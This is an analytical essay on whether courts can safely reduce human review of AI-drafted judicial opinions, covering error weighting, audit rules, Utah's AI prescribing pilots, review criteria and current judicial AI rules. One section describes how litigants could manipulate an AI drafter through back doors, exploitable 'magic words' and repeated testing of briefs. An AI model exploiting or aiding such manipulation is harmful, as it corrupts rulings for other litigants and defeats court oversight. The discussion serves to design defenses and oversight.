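| Total points | | 110 | 58 |

The AI made fewer errors, but by this measure they did almost twice as much damage. Most of the gap comes from ten errors, so some of it could be chance. The court should apply the margin to the points as well as to the number of errors, and on these numbers the AI would fail unless the margin were very wide.

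People will disagree about how much weight each kind of error should get. One way to set the weights is to ask experienced judges and litigants' lawyers how many harmless invented citations they would accept to prevent one wrongful eviction. Their answers won't be precise, but counting all errors equally gives a harmless invented citation the same weight as a wrongful eviction, which almost nobody would choose.

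### What ends a pass

A test result applies to a particular system drafting a particular mix of cases under the law at the time. Volokh chose his three-year cycle for replacing AI judges because people replace their computers and Microsoft updates Windows about that often. Three years now looks much too long, because OpenAI alone has replaced its leading models several times since 2024. A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop, but some events should void a passing result immediately.

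The most obvious reason for a test result to lapse is a change to the model. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer but scored far apart in the car accident experiment. A newer model will usually be better overall but may be worse at something the court relies on. Changes to the instructions, the legal database or the steps around the model can matter as much. The court's contract should forbid changes without notice, and the court should test a new version on the old cases and some new ones before using it. It should keep the test cases secret so that the developer can't train on them.

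A change in the docket can raise the error rate even if the AI stays the same. Suppose the AI makes serious errors in 0.5% of routine drafts and 10% of new-rule drafts. If new-rule drafts are 2% of the total, the overall rate is about 0.7%. If a new housing statute produces many unsettled questions and their share rises to 10%, the overall rate roughly doubles, to about 1.5%. A court may also try the AI on new kinds of work, as the Los Angeles contract allows, and a good result on civil motions would be weak evidence of how well the AI handles criminal cases.

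A change in the law usually invalidates only part of an AI's test results. When the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's damages cap in 2019, any earlier test of how well a drafter applied the cap would have become worthless, but a test on late appeals would have been unaffected. After such a change, a court could require review of every draft on that subject until the AI passed a test that included the new decision. Someone has to be responsible for noticing these changes, because the AI may keep writing fluent opinions under the old rule.

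### Litigants who write for the AI

Parties to a lawsuit have a strong incentive to learn what influences the AI drafter. Volokh considers hacking and exploitable glitches the main practical concerns about AI judges, and says they also apply to AI staff attorneys.

By hacking, he means changing the program itself. An outsider could break in, a rogue developer could sell access through a hidden back door, or a company that is often in court could have its own employees alter the software. Glitches are flaws already in the program. A system that learned from past cases might give weight to legally irrelevant words that happened to appear in winning briefs. A litigant who discovered this could add those words to a filing without changing the software.

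Human judges have similar weaknesses. People bribe and threaten them, and a party can hire a lawyer whom the judge likes. Volokh thinks the danger could be greater with an AI for two reasons. One program may handle a large share of a jurisdiction's cases, so finding its weakness is far more valuable than finding one judge's. People also know roughly how human judges go wrong and expect the effects to be modest, but they know much less about whether some set of "magic words" could reverse an AI's decision.

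The 300 clean drafts came from filings that lawyers wrote for human readers. If lawyers start writing for the AI, the new filings will no longer resemble that sample, and the 1% limit won't cover them. Dropping review makes this worse because it increases the reward for tricking the AI and removes a judge who might have noticed the draft's odd reasoning. Volokh expects judges to spot some of these problems, though not all.

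Publishing the program would help people find its flaws, since an advocacy group could check for racial bias without asking the government's permission. But a wealthy litigant could run thousands of versions of a brief through the same program and file the most successful one. Volokh compares this to mock juries, which well-funded parties already use to test their arguments. A court could give independent testers full access and limit everyone else's, but people could still practice on the commercial model the program is built on.

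When discussing juries, Volokh also suggests using several separately designed programs and requiring them to agree. For an AI staff attorney, the court could have a second developer's system draft an opinion from a neutral summary of the filings. If the two drafts reached different results, a person would read both. The programs may share weaknesses, especially if they were trained on similar text, so agreement between them wouldn't prove that a filing was free of manipulation. Any confirmed manipulation should suspend the pass for every type of case where the same trick could work.

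### Audits and a rule for restoring review

Some changes will go unnoticed, so a court that drops review needs a continuing audit. Suppose it releases about 417 opinions a month and auditors check 50 at random. If they find no errors in a month, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. If they find none in a year, after checking 600 drafts, that limit falls to 0.5%, provided the system and its cases haven't changed.

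The court also has to decide in advance what result will bring review back. One possible rule is to restore blanket review whenever a month's audit finds two or more serious errors. The rule would work as follows:

| True error rate | Serious errors released per month | Chance that one month's audit restores review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 3% |
| 2% | 8 | 26% |
| 5% | 21 | 72% |

With a good AI, a false alarm would occur about once every three years, which seems tolerable, and the rule would catch a severe decline quickly. But if the rate of seriously flawed opinions rose to 2%, the audit would take almost four months on average to restore review, and the court would release about 30 such opinions in that time. A larger audit would shorten the delay. The court could also add a rule based on the previous six months, so that one error in each of several months would count as a warning.

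The rule should take effect automatically. A court that has reassigned its staff and promised faster rulings will be tempted to count errors as leniently as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. Auditors from outside the court should decide what counts as an error, and the chief judge shouldn't be able to waive the result.

Restoring review protects only future litigants, so when an audit finds an error, the court also has to tell the parties and look for the same error in opinions it has already released. The search may be easier when an AI drafted the opinions than when a person did. If the AI misread a statute on security deposits, the court can search for every opinion that applied the statute and have people read them.

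A court can restore review only if it still has people who can do it. Volokh observes that if AI replaces all junior lawyers, decades later there may be nobody left who can edit its legal work. A court could lose that ability much sooner by eliminating its staff attorneys. The court would be wise to keep some of them and have them draft a small random share of cases, which would maintain their skills and provide new human drafts to compare with the AI's.

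### Utah's staged approach to AI prescribing

Utah is trying a version of the AI Promotion in medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatments to adults who sign up. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

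If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Samples of this size may be adequate for acne creams, since the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne, and a physician who finds a mistake the next day can change the treatment. They would be too small for eviction orders. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how harmful the rest were.

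Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, also grades disagreements by risk. A progress report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covering about the first three months, lists disagreements between the AI and its supervising clinicians that ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". At that point, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal.

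Accounts of that pilot differ on a point that matters for new legal rules. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can prescribe on its own in that class. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a first stage of 250 patients in total. If all 250 were clean, the limit for each class would be 1.2% under the first version. Under the second, ten equally common classes would have only 25 renewals each, and the limit would be about 11%.

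The progress report also mentions that outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. A similar finding would give a court little reassurance, because in most lawsuits at least one side would benefit from misleading the AI drafter.

Courts could copy some terms from Utah's contracts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from changing its safety protocol without the state's written consent and lets it share data with outside auditors whom the state has vetted. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI and lets the state or the company end the pilot at any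 time for any reason.

That freedom to stop is useful, but people can disagree about when to use it. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot on April 20, 2026. The state's AI office, which had recently reported no serious safety incidents, both ran the program and judged its safety. With an automatic rule, the board and the office could have agreed in advance on what evidence would require a suspension.

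Nolla's AI is also restricted to treatment plans that people have already approved. Courts couldn't easily restrict an AI staff attorney in the same way, because it may propose new legal rules, and nobody can list all the acceptable ones beforehand. A court that copied Utah's stages could move routine drafts through them one type at a time, but it should keep drafts that propose new legal rules in the first stage until they had passed a separate test.

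## When is it enough to review only some drafts?

Partial review is enough only if the court can identify the risky drafts before release and reading the rest isn't worth the effort.

### What a review is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, *d* the chance that the reviewer fixes it, and *L* the harm that fixing it avoids. Here *c* means the cost of the review, not the catch rate. A review is worthwhile when:

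*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a review costs $300 in judges' and clerks' time, and reviewers fix half of all serious errors. A routine draft has a 0.5% chance of a serious error, which would do $20,000 of harm. Reviewing it would avoid an average of $50 of harm (0.005 × 0.5 × $20,000), less than the review costs. A draft with a new legal rule has a 5% chance of a serious error, which would do $1 million of harm because a bad published rule might cost 500 later litigants $2,000 each. Reviewing that draft would avoid an average of $25,000 of harm for the same $300.

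Any dollar figure for a month in jail is crude, but the court rarely needs a precise one. The new-rule draft would be worth reviewing even if an error caused only $12,000 of harm, while a routine draft would be worth reviewing only if an error caused more than $120,000 of harm.

Reviewing a safe draft costs money in salaries, and in a court that is short of staff, it also makes other litigants wait longer. According to the think tank R Street, 68% of state courts had staff shortages in the past year.

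The rule also leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. If reviewers add a serious error to 1% of sound routine drafts, they do about $200 of harm per draft, four times the $50 they prevent. The court would then be better off not reviewing routine drafts even if review were free.

### Criteria that come from the case file

Courts can apply some criteria before anyone reads the draft. The easiest to apply is whether the opinion will set precedent. A federal appeals court could review only the opinions it plans to publish, which are about 13% of the total. These are the opinions in which a mistake can harm people outside the case. But the court would then release an unpublished opinion without review even if the ruling caused a family to lose their home.

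Someone who knows the case also has to decide whether to publish the opinion. A draft that changes a rule without saying so looks like a routine application of the old one, so a court that relied on the draft's description of itself might mark it unpublished. In nine states, intermediate appeals courts can decide appeals without writing anything, according to *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*. A criterion based on precedent would never select those appeals for review, though the decisions still bind the losing parties.

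Another option is to review every draft in which someone's liberty or family is at stake. R Street reports that Allison Goddard and Xavier Rodriguez, two federal judges who use AI in their work, refuse to use it for bail or custody decisions. This criterion covers cases in which a rare error would do great harm. It leaves out a draft that sets a new rule in a $900 dispute over a security deposit, and it covers a lot of harmless paperwork, such as an order moving a custody hearing to Thursday. Courts could avoid reviewing some of that paperwork by looking at what the order does instead of the type of case.

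Contested facts are a good reason for review when witnesses contradict each other and the AI has only a transcript. But a court that reviews only drafts with contested facts could miss errors about undisputed ones. When Judge Neals refused to dismiss the CorMedix lawsuit, the case was at a stage where judges generally assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, yet his opinion wrongly attributed statements to the defendants. Limiting review to contested facts also works badly for people who don't respond. A tenant who never answers an eviction suit contests nothing, so the court would release the order against her without human review.

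### Criteria that depend on the draft

Volokh's criterion, whether a draft contains a new legal rule, most directly targets the weakness he worries about, but the court first needs a way to identify those drafts. It could ask the AI to flag its own new rules, but an AI that has accidentally misstated an old holding will probably not flag the result as new, so a separate system or a person should do the screening. Even a perfect screen for new rules would miss other serious errors, such as the 11 invented plaintiffs in the Mississippi order.

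Low model confidence is easier to check. The court can have the AI rate its confidence, or run the same case ten times and see whether the result changes. This should catch close cases, where small differences in wording affect the outcome, but it misses errors that the AI makes consistently. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong state's law in every Wyoming run, so repeating the runs would not have revealed the error. A court that uses the AI's stated confidence should compare it with how often the drafts are correct. If the AI reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 drafts, about 50 should turn out to be wrong. If 200 are wrong, the court can't treat 95% as the AI's actual accuracy.

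The court could also have another developer's model decide the same case, and have a person review the draft if the results differ. Disagreement may be a useful sign of unsettled law as well as error. If one model treats a text message as written notice and the other doesn't, the precedents may not settle the question. But suppose the drafting model reaches the wrong result in 1% of cases, and the second model makes the same mistake in 40% of those. Comparing results would then miss wrong results in 0.4% of all drafts, and it wouldn't detect invented citations in drafts that reach the right result. The models can also agree on an open question, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did under South Dakota's flexible standard.

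Finally, the court could review a draft whenever a party asks. The parties know the record best, and in both the New Jersey and the Mississippi cases the losing side's lawyers found the first errors. The parties would need to see the draft before release, as they do with tentative rulings in California. This criterion works worst for people without lawyers, who may not recognize a mistake. It also does little to protect future litigants, because the winner has no reason to complain about a bad new rule and the loser may care only about the result. A party who benefits from delay will ask for review every time. The court could require each request to identify a specific mistake, and have a clerk help people without lawyers write their requests.

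These criteria work better together, so a court could review any draft that meets at least one of them. The court would still miss some cases that look routine but would make a judge hesitate, such as a correct eviction order issued two days before the tenant's rent assistance arrives. Lawyers have started to worry about this. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) expects overburdened courts to find AI drafting irresistible and wants them to have both "the machine" and "the conscience".

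### How good the screen has to be

Suppose a court's AI writes 5,000 drafts a year and 100 of them, or 2%, contain new rules. A screen flags 80 of these and misses 20. The court reviews the 80 flagged drafts, which leaves 4,920 unflagged. Reviewing a draft is worth $25,000 if it is one of the 20 the screen missed and $50 if it is routine, so reviewing an unflagged draft is worth about $150 on average. Since a review costs $300, the court should release the unflagged drafts without review.

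The answer changes if the screen is worse:

| New-rule drafts the screen misses | Average harm avoided by reviewing an unflagged draft |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | $50 |
| 20 of 100 | $151 |
| 50 of 100 | $302 |
| 100 of 100 | $549 |

Once the screen misses about half of the new-rule drafts, reviewing every draft is worthwhile. This supports Volokh's suggestion that humans should perhaps review all of the drafts, even if the AI is bad only at new rules. The routine drafts are equally safe in every row of the table, but the court reads them because it can't tell which ones are routine.

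Reviewing every draft can also be worth the cost if the AI makes serious errors in more kinds of drafts than the court thought. If 3% of routine drafts contained a serious error, reviewing one would avoid $300 of harm on average, and the court would break even on routine drafts alone.

A court with a weak screen should first try making it more sensitive. With these figures, a draft is worth reviewing if it has about a 1% chance of containing a new rule, so the screen can raise many false alarms and still be useful. Suppose a more sensitive setting finds 15 of the 20 missed drafts but also flags 500 routine ones. Reviewing the routine drafts costs the court $125,000 after subtracting the harm that those reviews prevent, while catching the 15 missed drafts is worth about $370,000.

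The calculation assumes that the drafts the screen misses are like the ones it finds, but they may not be. A draft that announces a new rule is easy to find, and its author, human or AI, has at least treated the point as new. A draft that drops a requirement from an old test without saying so is harder to find and more likely to be wrong. A reviewer who isn't looking for a new rule is also less likely to notice the omission. The court should therefore measure the screen's miss rate using drafts that contain unannounced new rules, and include some unflagged drafts in its audits.

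### When reviewers miss most errors

If reviewers fix only 10% of serious errors, reviewing a routine draft avoids $10 of harm and reviewing a new-rule draft avoids $5,000. Reviewing the new-rule drafts still pays, but reviewing every draft doesn't. Even without a screen, reviewing every draft would avoid an average of only about $110 of harm per draft. Reviewers would have to fix at least 27% of serious errors for blanket review to pay in this example.

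Reviewers are probably better at fixing some errors than others. They might fix half of the errors in routine drafts, where many mistakes are easy to look up, but only 10% of the badly fitting new rules. Reviewing the average draft would then be worth about $149, again too little to justify reviewing every draft. So Volokh's suggestion that humans review every draft depends on reviewers being fairly good at spotting the mistakes that the AI is bad at avoiding.

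New-rule drafts are still risky when reviewers catch few errors. Each carries an expected harm of $50,000, and a reviewer who fixes 10% of errors leaves $45,000 of it. The court could get much more from a few careful reviews than from many quick ones. Suppose a lawyer spends two days comparing a new-rule draft with the precedents, which costs $3,000, and has a 60% chance of fixing a serious error. That review avoids $30,000 of expected harm, for a net gain of $27,000, compared with $4,700 for the quick review. If careful review doesn't work either, a person should write the new-rule opinions.

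### One error in thousands of cases

The errors considered so far each affect one draft or one published rule. An AI can also make the same mistake in every routine case that raises the same issue. Suppose the legislature passes a law on late rent fees, the court expects 4,000 drafts that apply it, and there is a 0.5% chance that the AI misreads the law. If it does, all 4,000 drafts will be wrong.

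The chance that any one draft is wrong is still 0.5%, and the harm in each case is still $20,000. But a reviewer who catches the mistake in one draft can now prevent it in all of them, which avoids $80 million of harm. With a 50% catch rate, the first review is worth $200,000. The second is worth half as much, because it matters only if the first reviewer missed the mistake. The value keeps halving, so the tenth review is worth about $390 and the eleventh about $195. The court should therefore review ten of these drafts and release the other 3,990 without review.

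A low catch rate here means the court should review more drafts rather than fewer. If reviewers have only a 10% chance of noticing the mistake, the court should review 47 drafts instead of ten, because it needs more attempts to find the mistake and finding it is still worth millions.

This plan works only if the court holds all the drafts until reviewers have read the first ten and reported what they found. If a judge corrects a draft without reporting the mistake, only that tenant benefits, and the review is worth $50 again. The figures also depend on each reviewer having an independent chance of noticing the mistake, but a misreading that one judge accepts may well seem right to the next nine. At least one lawyer should read the statute and write down what it requires before seeing any of the drafts.

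Because an AI can repeat the same error across drafts, it is also useful for courts to review the first few drafts on any issue that is new to the AI. The same goes for the first drafts on every common issue after the court installs a new version of the model.

### Criminal appeals

Criminal appeals are a hard example. Adam Unikowsky, the appellate lawyer who had Claude decide Supreme Court cases, discusses them in his essay *Automating Criminal Appeals*. Many of these appeals raise familiar arguments under settled law, which makes them look suitable for release without review. But the appellant may be in prison, so a rule requiring review whenever someone's liberty is at stake would send nearly all of them to a judge.

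Suppose a serious error in a criminal appeal does $200,000 of harm, a figure that is probably too low when the prison sentence is long. If a review costs $300 and catches half of such errors, then under the rule a judge should read every draft unless the AI makes serious errors in fewer than 0.3% of them. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, the court would need about 1,000 drafts in a row without a serious error.

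Results from the Supreme Court may not carry over to ordinary criminal appeals. In July 2025, Unikowsky tested Claude Opus 4 on *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued himself. He gave it the written arguments and the main precedents, asked it the justices' questions, and concluded that an AI would do better than the average Supreme Court advocate. Ho and Martin report that many of the answers sounded plausible, but that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. Claude also had excellent briefs to work from, whereas in a criminal appeal, an overworked lawyer may have left out the best argument, and an AI that only responds to the briefs won't find it.

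Some drafts can get a shorter review than others. In the 1980s, screening by staff attorneys let judges on a California appeals court in Sacramento spend less time on some criminal appeals, according to *Managing Criminal Appeals Process*. A court with an AI drafter could similarly give every draft at least a short review and save its longest reviews for unusual appeals. A short review costs less than $300, so it could be worthwhile for drafts that don't justify a full one.

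### The state courts' risk levels

The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises American state courts, recommends matching human oversight to risk. Its guidance comes from a consortium it runs with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells legal AI tools. The August 2025 version, National Center for State Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025), sets out four levels:

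| Risk | Examples | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Summarizing meetings, drafting emails | Supervise generally |
| Moderate | Legal research, help with routine procedural filings | Verify the content |
| High | Drafting a substantive opinion, predicting reoffending | Review and revise actively, and make the decision |
| Unacceptable | Automating decisions about incarceration, family, health or housing | Not let AI decide, even with a person involved |

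Six months earlier, the National Center for State Courts' *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) had rated drafting an opinion as a moderate risk. The newer guidance bases its rating on the "direct impact on legal precedent and individual rights" of substantive opinions. Readers can easily pick up the wrong version. For example, R Street's 2026 article still lists opinion drafting as moderate risk.

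Under these levels, a person has to read every opinion before the court releases it. Substantive opinions all need active review. Routine orders fall somewhere between moderate and high risk, and even a moderate-risk document needs a person to verify it. The risk level only changes how closely that person reads. The guidance says a task's risk rating may change as the technology develops, so a court with very good test results could argue for a lower one.

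The top level differs because review may not be enough. The center includes in this level cases in which even an AI's first draft could improperly influence the judge, "even if subconsciously", and judgments about whether a witness is credible. In such cases, the court should keep AI out of both the drafting and the decision.

The boundary is less clear for housing. If a judge decides an eviction case and then has an AI write the opinion, the judge is using AI to draft, which is high-risk but allowed. If the AI proposes the result and the judge approves it in two minutes, the AI has arguably made the decision. The guidance would forbid that, but the opinion could look identical in both cases.

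### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers such cases, introduced an AI system that drafts the decisions, called awards. The association restricts which cases the AI can handle and has a person review every award.

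The American Arbitration Association's system accepts only two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that limiting the system to documents excludes any case that depends on witness testimony or credibility. The association says the system is "not yet" suited to complex or subjective cases in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

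The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to agree to the process. The AI summarizes each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can comment on the summaries. It then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The association can remove a case that turns out to be unsuitable for the process.

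Courts could copy the step in which the parties check the summaries. The parties know the facts, and their check catches mistakes about the record early. A judge who later reads the draft can spend more time on the law.

Other parts of the process would also be worrying in a court. The AI selects the human arbitrator who will review its draft, although either party can object and get a replacement. An AI that assigned its own drafts to judges might send more of them to judges who rarely make changes. The arbitrator also has little time, because the award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After the award is issued, the parties can ask the arbitrator to fix only clerical, typographical or calculation errors, so mistakes about the law or the evidence have to be caught before then.

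The association reports that early cases finished 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. If those figures hold up, an AI drafter can save a good deal of money even when a person reviews everything it writes, so courts may not have to give up review to get most of the benefit. An arbitration award doesn't bind later litigants, so a bad new rule in one does less harm than the same rule in a published opinion. Reviewing every award is therefore more cautious than reviewing every opinion in an appeals court would be.

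The parties to an arbitration never see the AI's draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it unchanged. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect this without an obvious sign such as an invented case. A court could make overreliance easier to detect by keeping every AI draft with the signed opinion and recording how long the reviewer had the draft open. These records would show, for example, whether a judge had approved 40 unchanged drafts in an hour, which is too little time to read them all.

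## Is human review required even if the AI is as good as a judge?

The American Arbitration Association has an arbitrator review every award its AI drafts, and most courts that have issued rules on AI also expect a person to check its work. None of the leading rules makes an exception for an AI that has passed a test like Volokh's, so a court that followed them would keep reviewing drafts even if the AI wrote better opinions than its judges. A better AI could resolve the concerns about accuracy behind these rules, but some of the other reasons for them would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake.

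### The rules in force

In July 2025, the American federal judiciary's AI task force sent all federal judges and their staff interim guidance, which is only advisory. The courts haven't published it, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Senator Grassley. Under the guidance, anyone who uses AI should independently verify everything it produces and remains accountable for the work. Judges shouldn't delegate "core judicial functions" such as deciding cases, and they should use extreme caution if AI helps them with novel legal questions. Volokh's worry about new legal rules concerns much the same questions.

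The guidance doesn't prohibit AI drafting, and it only makes recommendations, so a judge who released an AI's draft unread would be ignoring it without breaking any binding rule in it. The courts had not replaced the guidance as of September 2026. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the task force, expected more recommendations over the following year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report.

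In England and Wales, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, as Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. That covers a two-line summary as well as a draft judgment. The requirement comes from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued on October 9, 2026. AI also may not determine the outcome or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

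This seems to leave room for a judge to decide a case, work out the reasons, have an AI write them up and then check the text. But the courts' pilots have concentrated on lower-risk work such as transcripts, redaction and chronologies. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's separate guidance for individual judges, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), also applies to clerks and judicial assistants, so a judge can't avoid it by having an assistant use the AI.

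Quebec's courts have gone further and barred AI from drafting reasons. Their joint guidelines of September 2026 apply to judges from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that judges also may not use generative AI to decide the outcome, assess evidence or characterize the facts. They may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, or to find information in specified sources, as long as they verify the result. But under the guidelines, judges should also not give AI tools their draft judgments, so the permission to edit text may not cover judgments.

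In the Court of Québec's *Judges’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the courts explain that they particularly wanted rules for while they had no authorized, secure AI tool. A secure tool would solve the confidentiality problem, but the ban on using AI to draft reasons would probably remain, because the courts base it on their view that judging is "an intrinsically human function".

California asks less of its judges. Under Standard 10.80, a guideline in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), a judge who uses generative AI in deciding cases "should take reasonable steps to verify" that the material is accurate, including material that others prepared, and should consider whether to disclose the use of AI. Any court that allows AI must also adopt a policy that requires staff to take such steps. So a research attorney who drafts a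 ruling with AI has a duty to verify it, but the judge who signs it is only advised to. Neither provision clearly requires anyone to read the whole draft, because running a citation checker on a routine order might count as a reasonable step.

California's governor signed SB 574, a law on AI in legal work, on September 30, 2026, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version would have required judges to disclose whether they or anyone helping them had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Legislators dropped that requirement. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), only directs the Judicial Council to revisit Standard 10.80 publicly and revise it as necessary, with no deadline. Lawyers, however, must disclose their use of generative AI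 in every document they submit to the court, though they may never learn whether the court used it to write the ruling.

SB 574 is stricter with arbitrators, who may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The law doesn't define that process. An arbitrator who approves an award after an AI has analyzed the issues and drafted the result may well have delegated part of it. The American Arbitration Association, which opposed the bill, may have to change its AI-led process for California cases. It is also unclear whether two businesses could still agree to have no human arbitrator, which is how Volokh expected AI judging to begin.

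The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if a court will use it to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Suppliers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding, adds that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity".

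These provisions don't explicitly require a person to check every draft. The EU's legislators could have written such a requirement, as they did for remote biometric identification, where the Act generally forbids acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. A court could argue that reviewing a sample of routine orders is effective oversight, though the recital would count against releasing decisions that no judge had made. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

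| Rules | May AI draft the reasons? | Must a person review every draft? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance | Yes, with extreme caution on novel questions | Recommended, not required |
| England and Wales | Apparently, if the judge does the reasoning | Yes |
| Quebec | No | Yes, for the few uses allowed |
| California judges | Yes | They should take "reasonable steps" to verify |
| California arbitrators | Unclear | No explicit requirement, but they can't delegate decisions |
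| EU AI Act | Yes, under the duties for high-risk systems | No explicit requirement, but people must be able to oversee and override the AI |

### Whether only a person can hold judicial power

The US Constitution gives federal judicial power to courts whose judges "hold their Offices during good Behaviour" and whose pay Congress can't cut while they serve. The president nominates these judges, the Senate confirms them, and they swear to do "equal right to the poor and to the rich". An AI has no salary to protect and can't take a binding oath.

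Volokh accepts the legal part of this argument, conceding that AI judges would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions. But he thinks voters and legislators could make those changes if AI systems pass his tests, so he doesn't treat the need for them as evidence that AI judging is wrong. That is a fair answer for a thought experiment about the future. It doesn't help a court that wants to stop reading drafts next year, because that court would be letting the AI decide cases before the constitutions had changed.

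Under the constitutional argument, a judge must decide the case, which doesn't always mean reading every document. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allow a clerk to enter judgment without a judge if the defendant never responds to a lawsuit over a fixed sum of money. Little is left to decide once the plaintiff has shown the amount. An AI that prepared only these judgments would raise few constitutional concerns, although a defendant who didn't respond might still want someone to check the calculation.

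Published opinions are different because their reasoning binds other people. Suppose an appeals judge reads the briefs, votes to refuse a late appeal and lets the court publish an AI-written opinion that no judge has read. The judge has decided the dispute between the parties, but the opinion also sets a rule that litigants with lawyers can never use a mail delay as an excuse. Nobody with judicial power chose that rule, so even if it is excellent, the court has let the AI make law. The AI's lack of authority is therefore a second reason to review drafts that contain new rules, and unlike Volokh's reason, it applies even if the AI writes good ones.

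### Someone to answer for the decision

Quebec's judges put accountability at the center of their guidelines. They write that generative AI "is not subject to any form of accountability" and that a judge can't blame the tool for an error. The argument is that a person who loses a home or a child in court is owed a decision by someone who can be held accountable for it.

The argument that someone must answer for a decision is weaker than it sounds if answering for it means being punished. Federal judges serve for life, and people generally can't sue them for damages over their rulings. A losing party's main protection is an appeal, and the law could also allow appeals from an AI's decisions. Volokh's scheme also makes someone answerable for the AI as a whole, since his evaluators would choose a new AI every few years.

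But judges can also answer for a decision by standing behind its reasons. After the errors of 2025, Judges Neals and Wingate had to explain in writing what happened in their chambers. If a court had knowingly released the same orders unread, the chief judge could have explained why the court trusted the AI, and the developer could have explained how the system worked. But neither could have explained why an order went against a particular party without first reading it. The AI could have produced more explanation on request, but nobody would have been committed to it.

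A judge can stand behind reasons only after reading and accepting them, so this version of the argument does require review of every opinion, and enough time for that review. Without both, the losing party gets little more than a named judge to complain about.

### Judges who already sign other people's drafts

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who later ran the American Arbitration Association, thinks critics of AI drafting have forgotten how courts work. In *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (McCormack, 2026), she responds to Arthur Gilbert, a retired California appeals judge who asked ChatGPT for two paragraphs in his own style, found them "not bad" and was horrified. She argues that every objection he raises applies equally to law clerks and staff attorneys. They draft rulings every day, and the judge reviews and signs them and remains the decision-maker.

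If a judge may sign a staff attorney's opinion after careful review, it is hard to see why the same words would be illegitimate because an AI wrote them. This is a strong reply to people who object to AI drafting as such. Quebec's ban needs another justification, and the best one is probably that writing tests a decision. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning they can't find a good argument for a result that seemed right. An AI can write a fluent opinion for almost any result, so the judge never gets that warning. But a judge who hands the writing to a staff attorney may miss it too, unless the attorney reports the problem.

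McCormack's comparison doesn't justify releasing drafts unread, and she doesn't claim it does. She has said that courts "should always have humans in the loop", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. Human drafting is also more controversial than she suggests when she writes that no one has ever called it an abdication of judicial authority. Richard Posner and Alex Kozinski criticized courts for approving staff attorneys' work with little thought. If that practice is wrong, it is a reason to improve the review of human drafts and doesn't justify reviewing AI drafts just as badly.

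Human drafters are also accountable for their work. A staff attorney is usually a licensed lawyer with professional duties. An attorney who thinks the judge's outline misreads a case can object, and can refuse to write something dishonest. The judge can later ask the attorney which part of the record was hardest to reconcile with the result. When an AI replaces the attorney, the judge becomes the only person responsible for the draft, so the same quick review gives the parties less protection.

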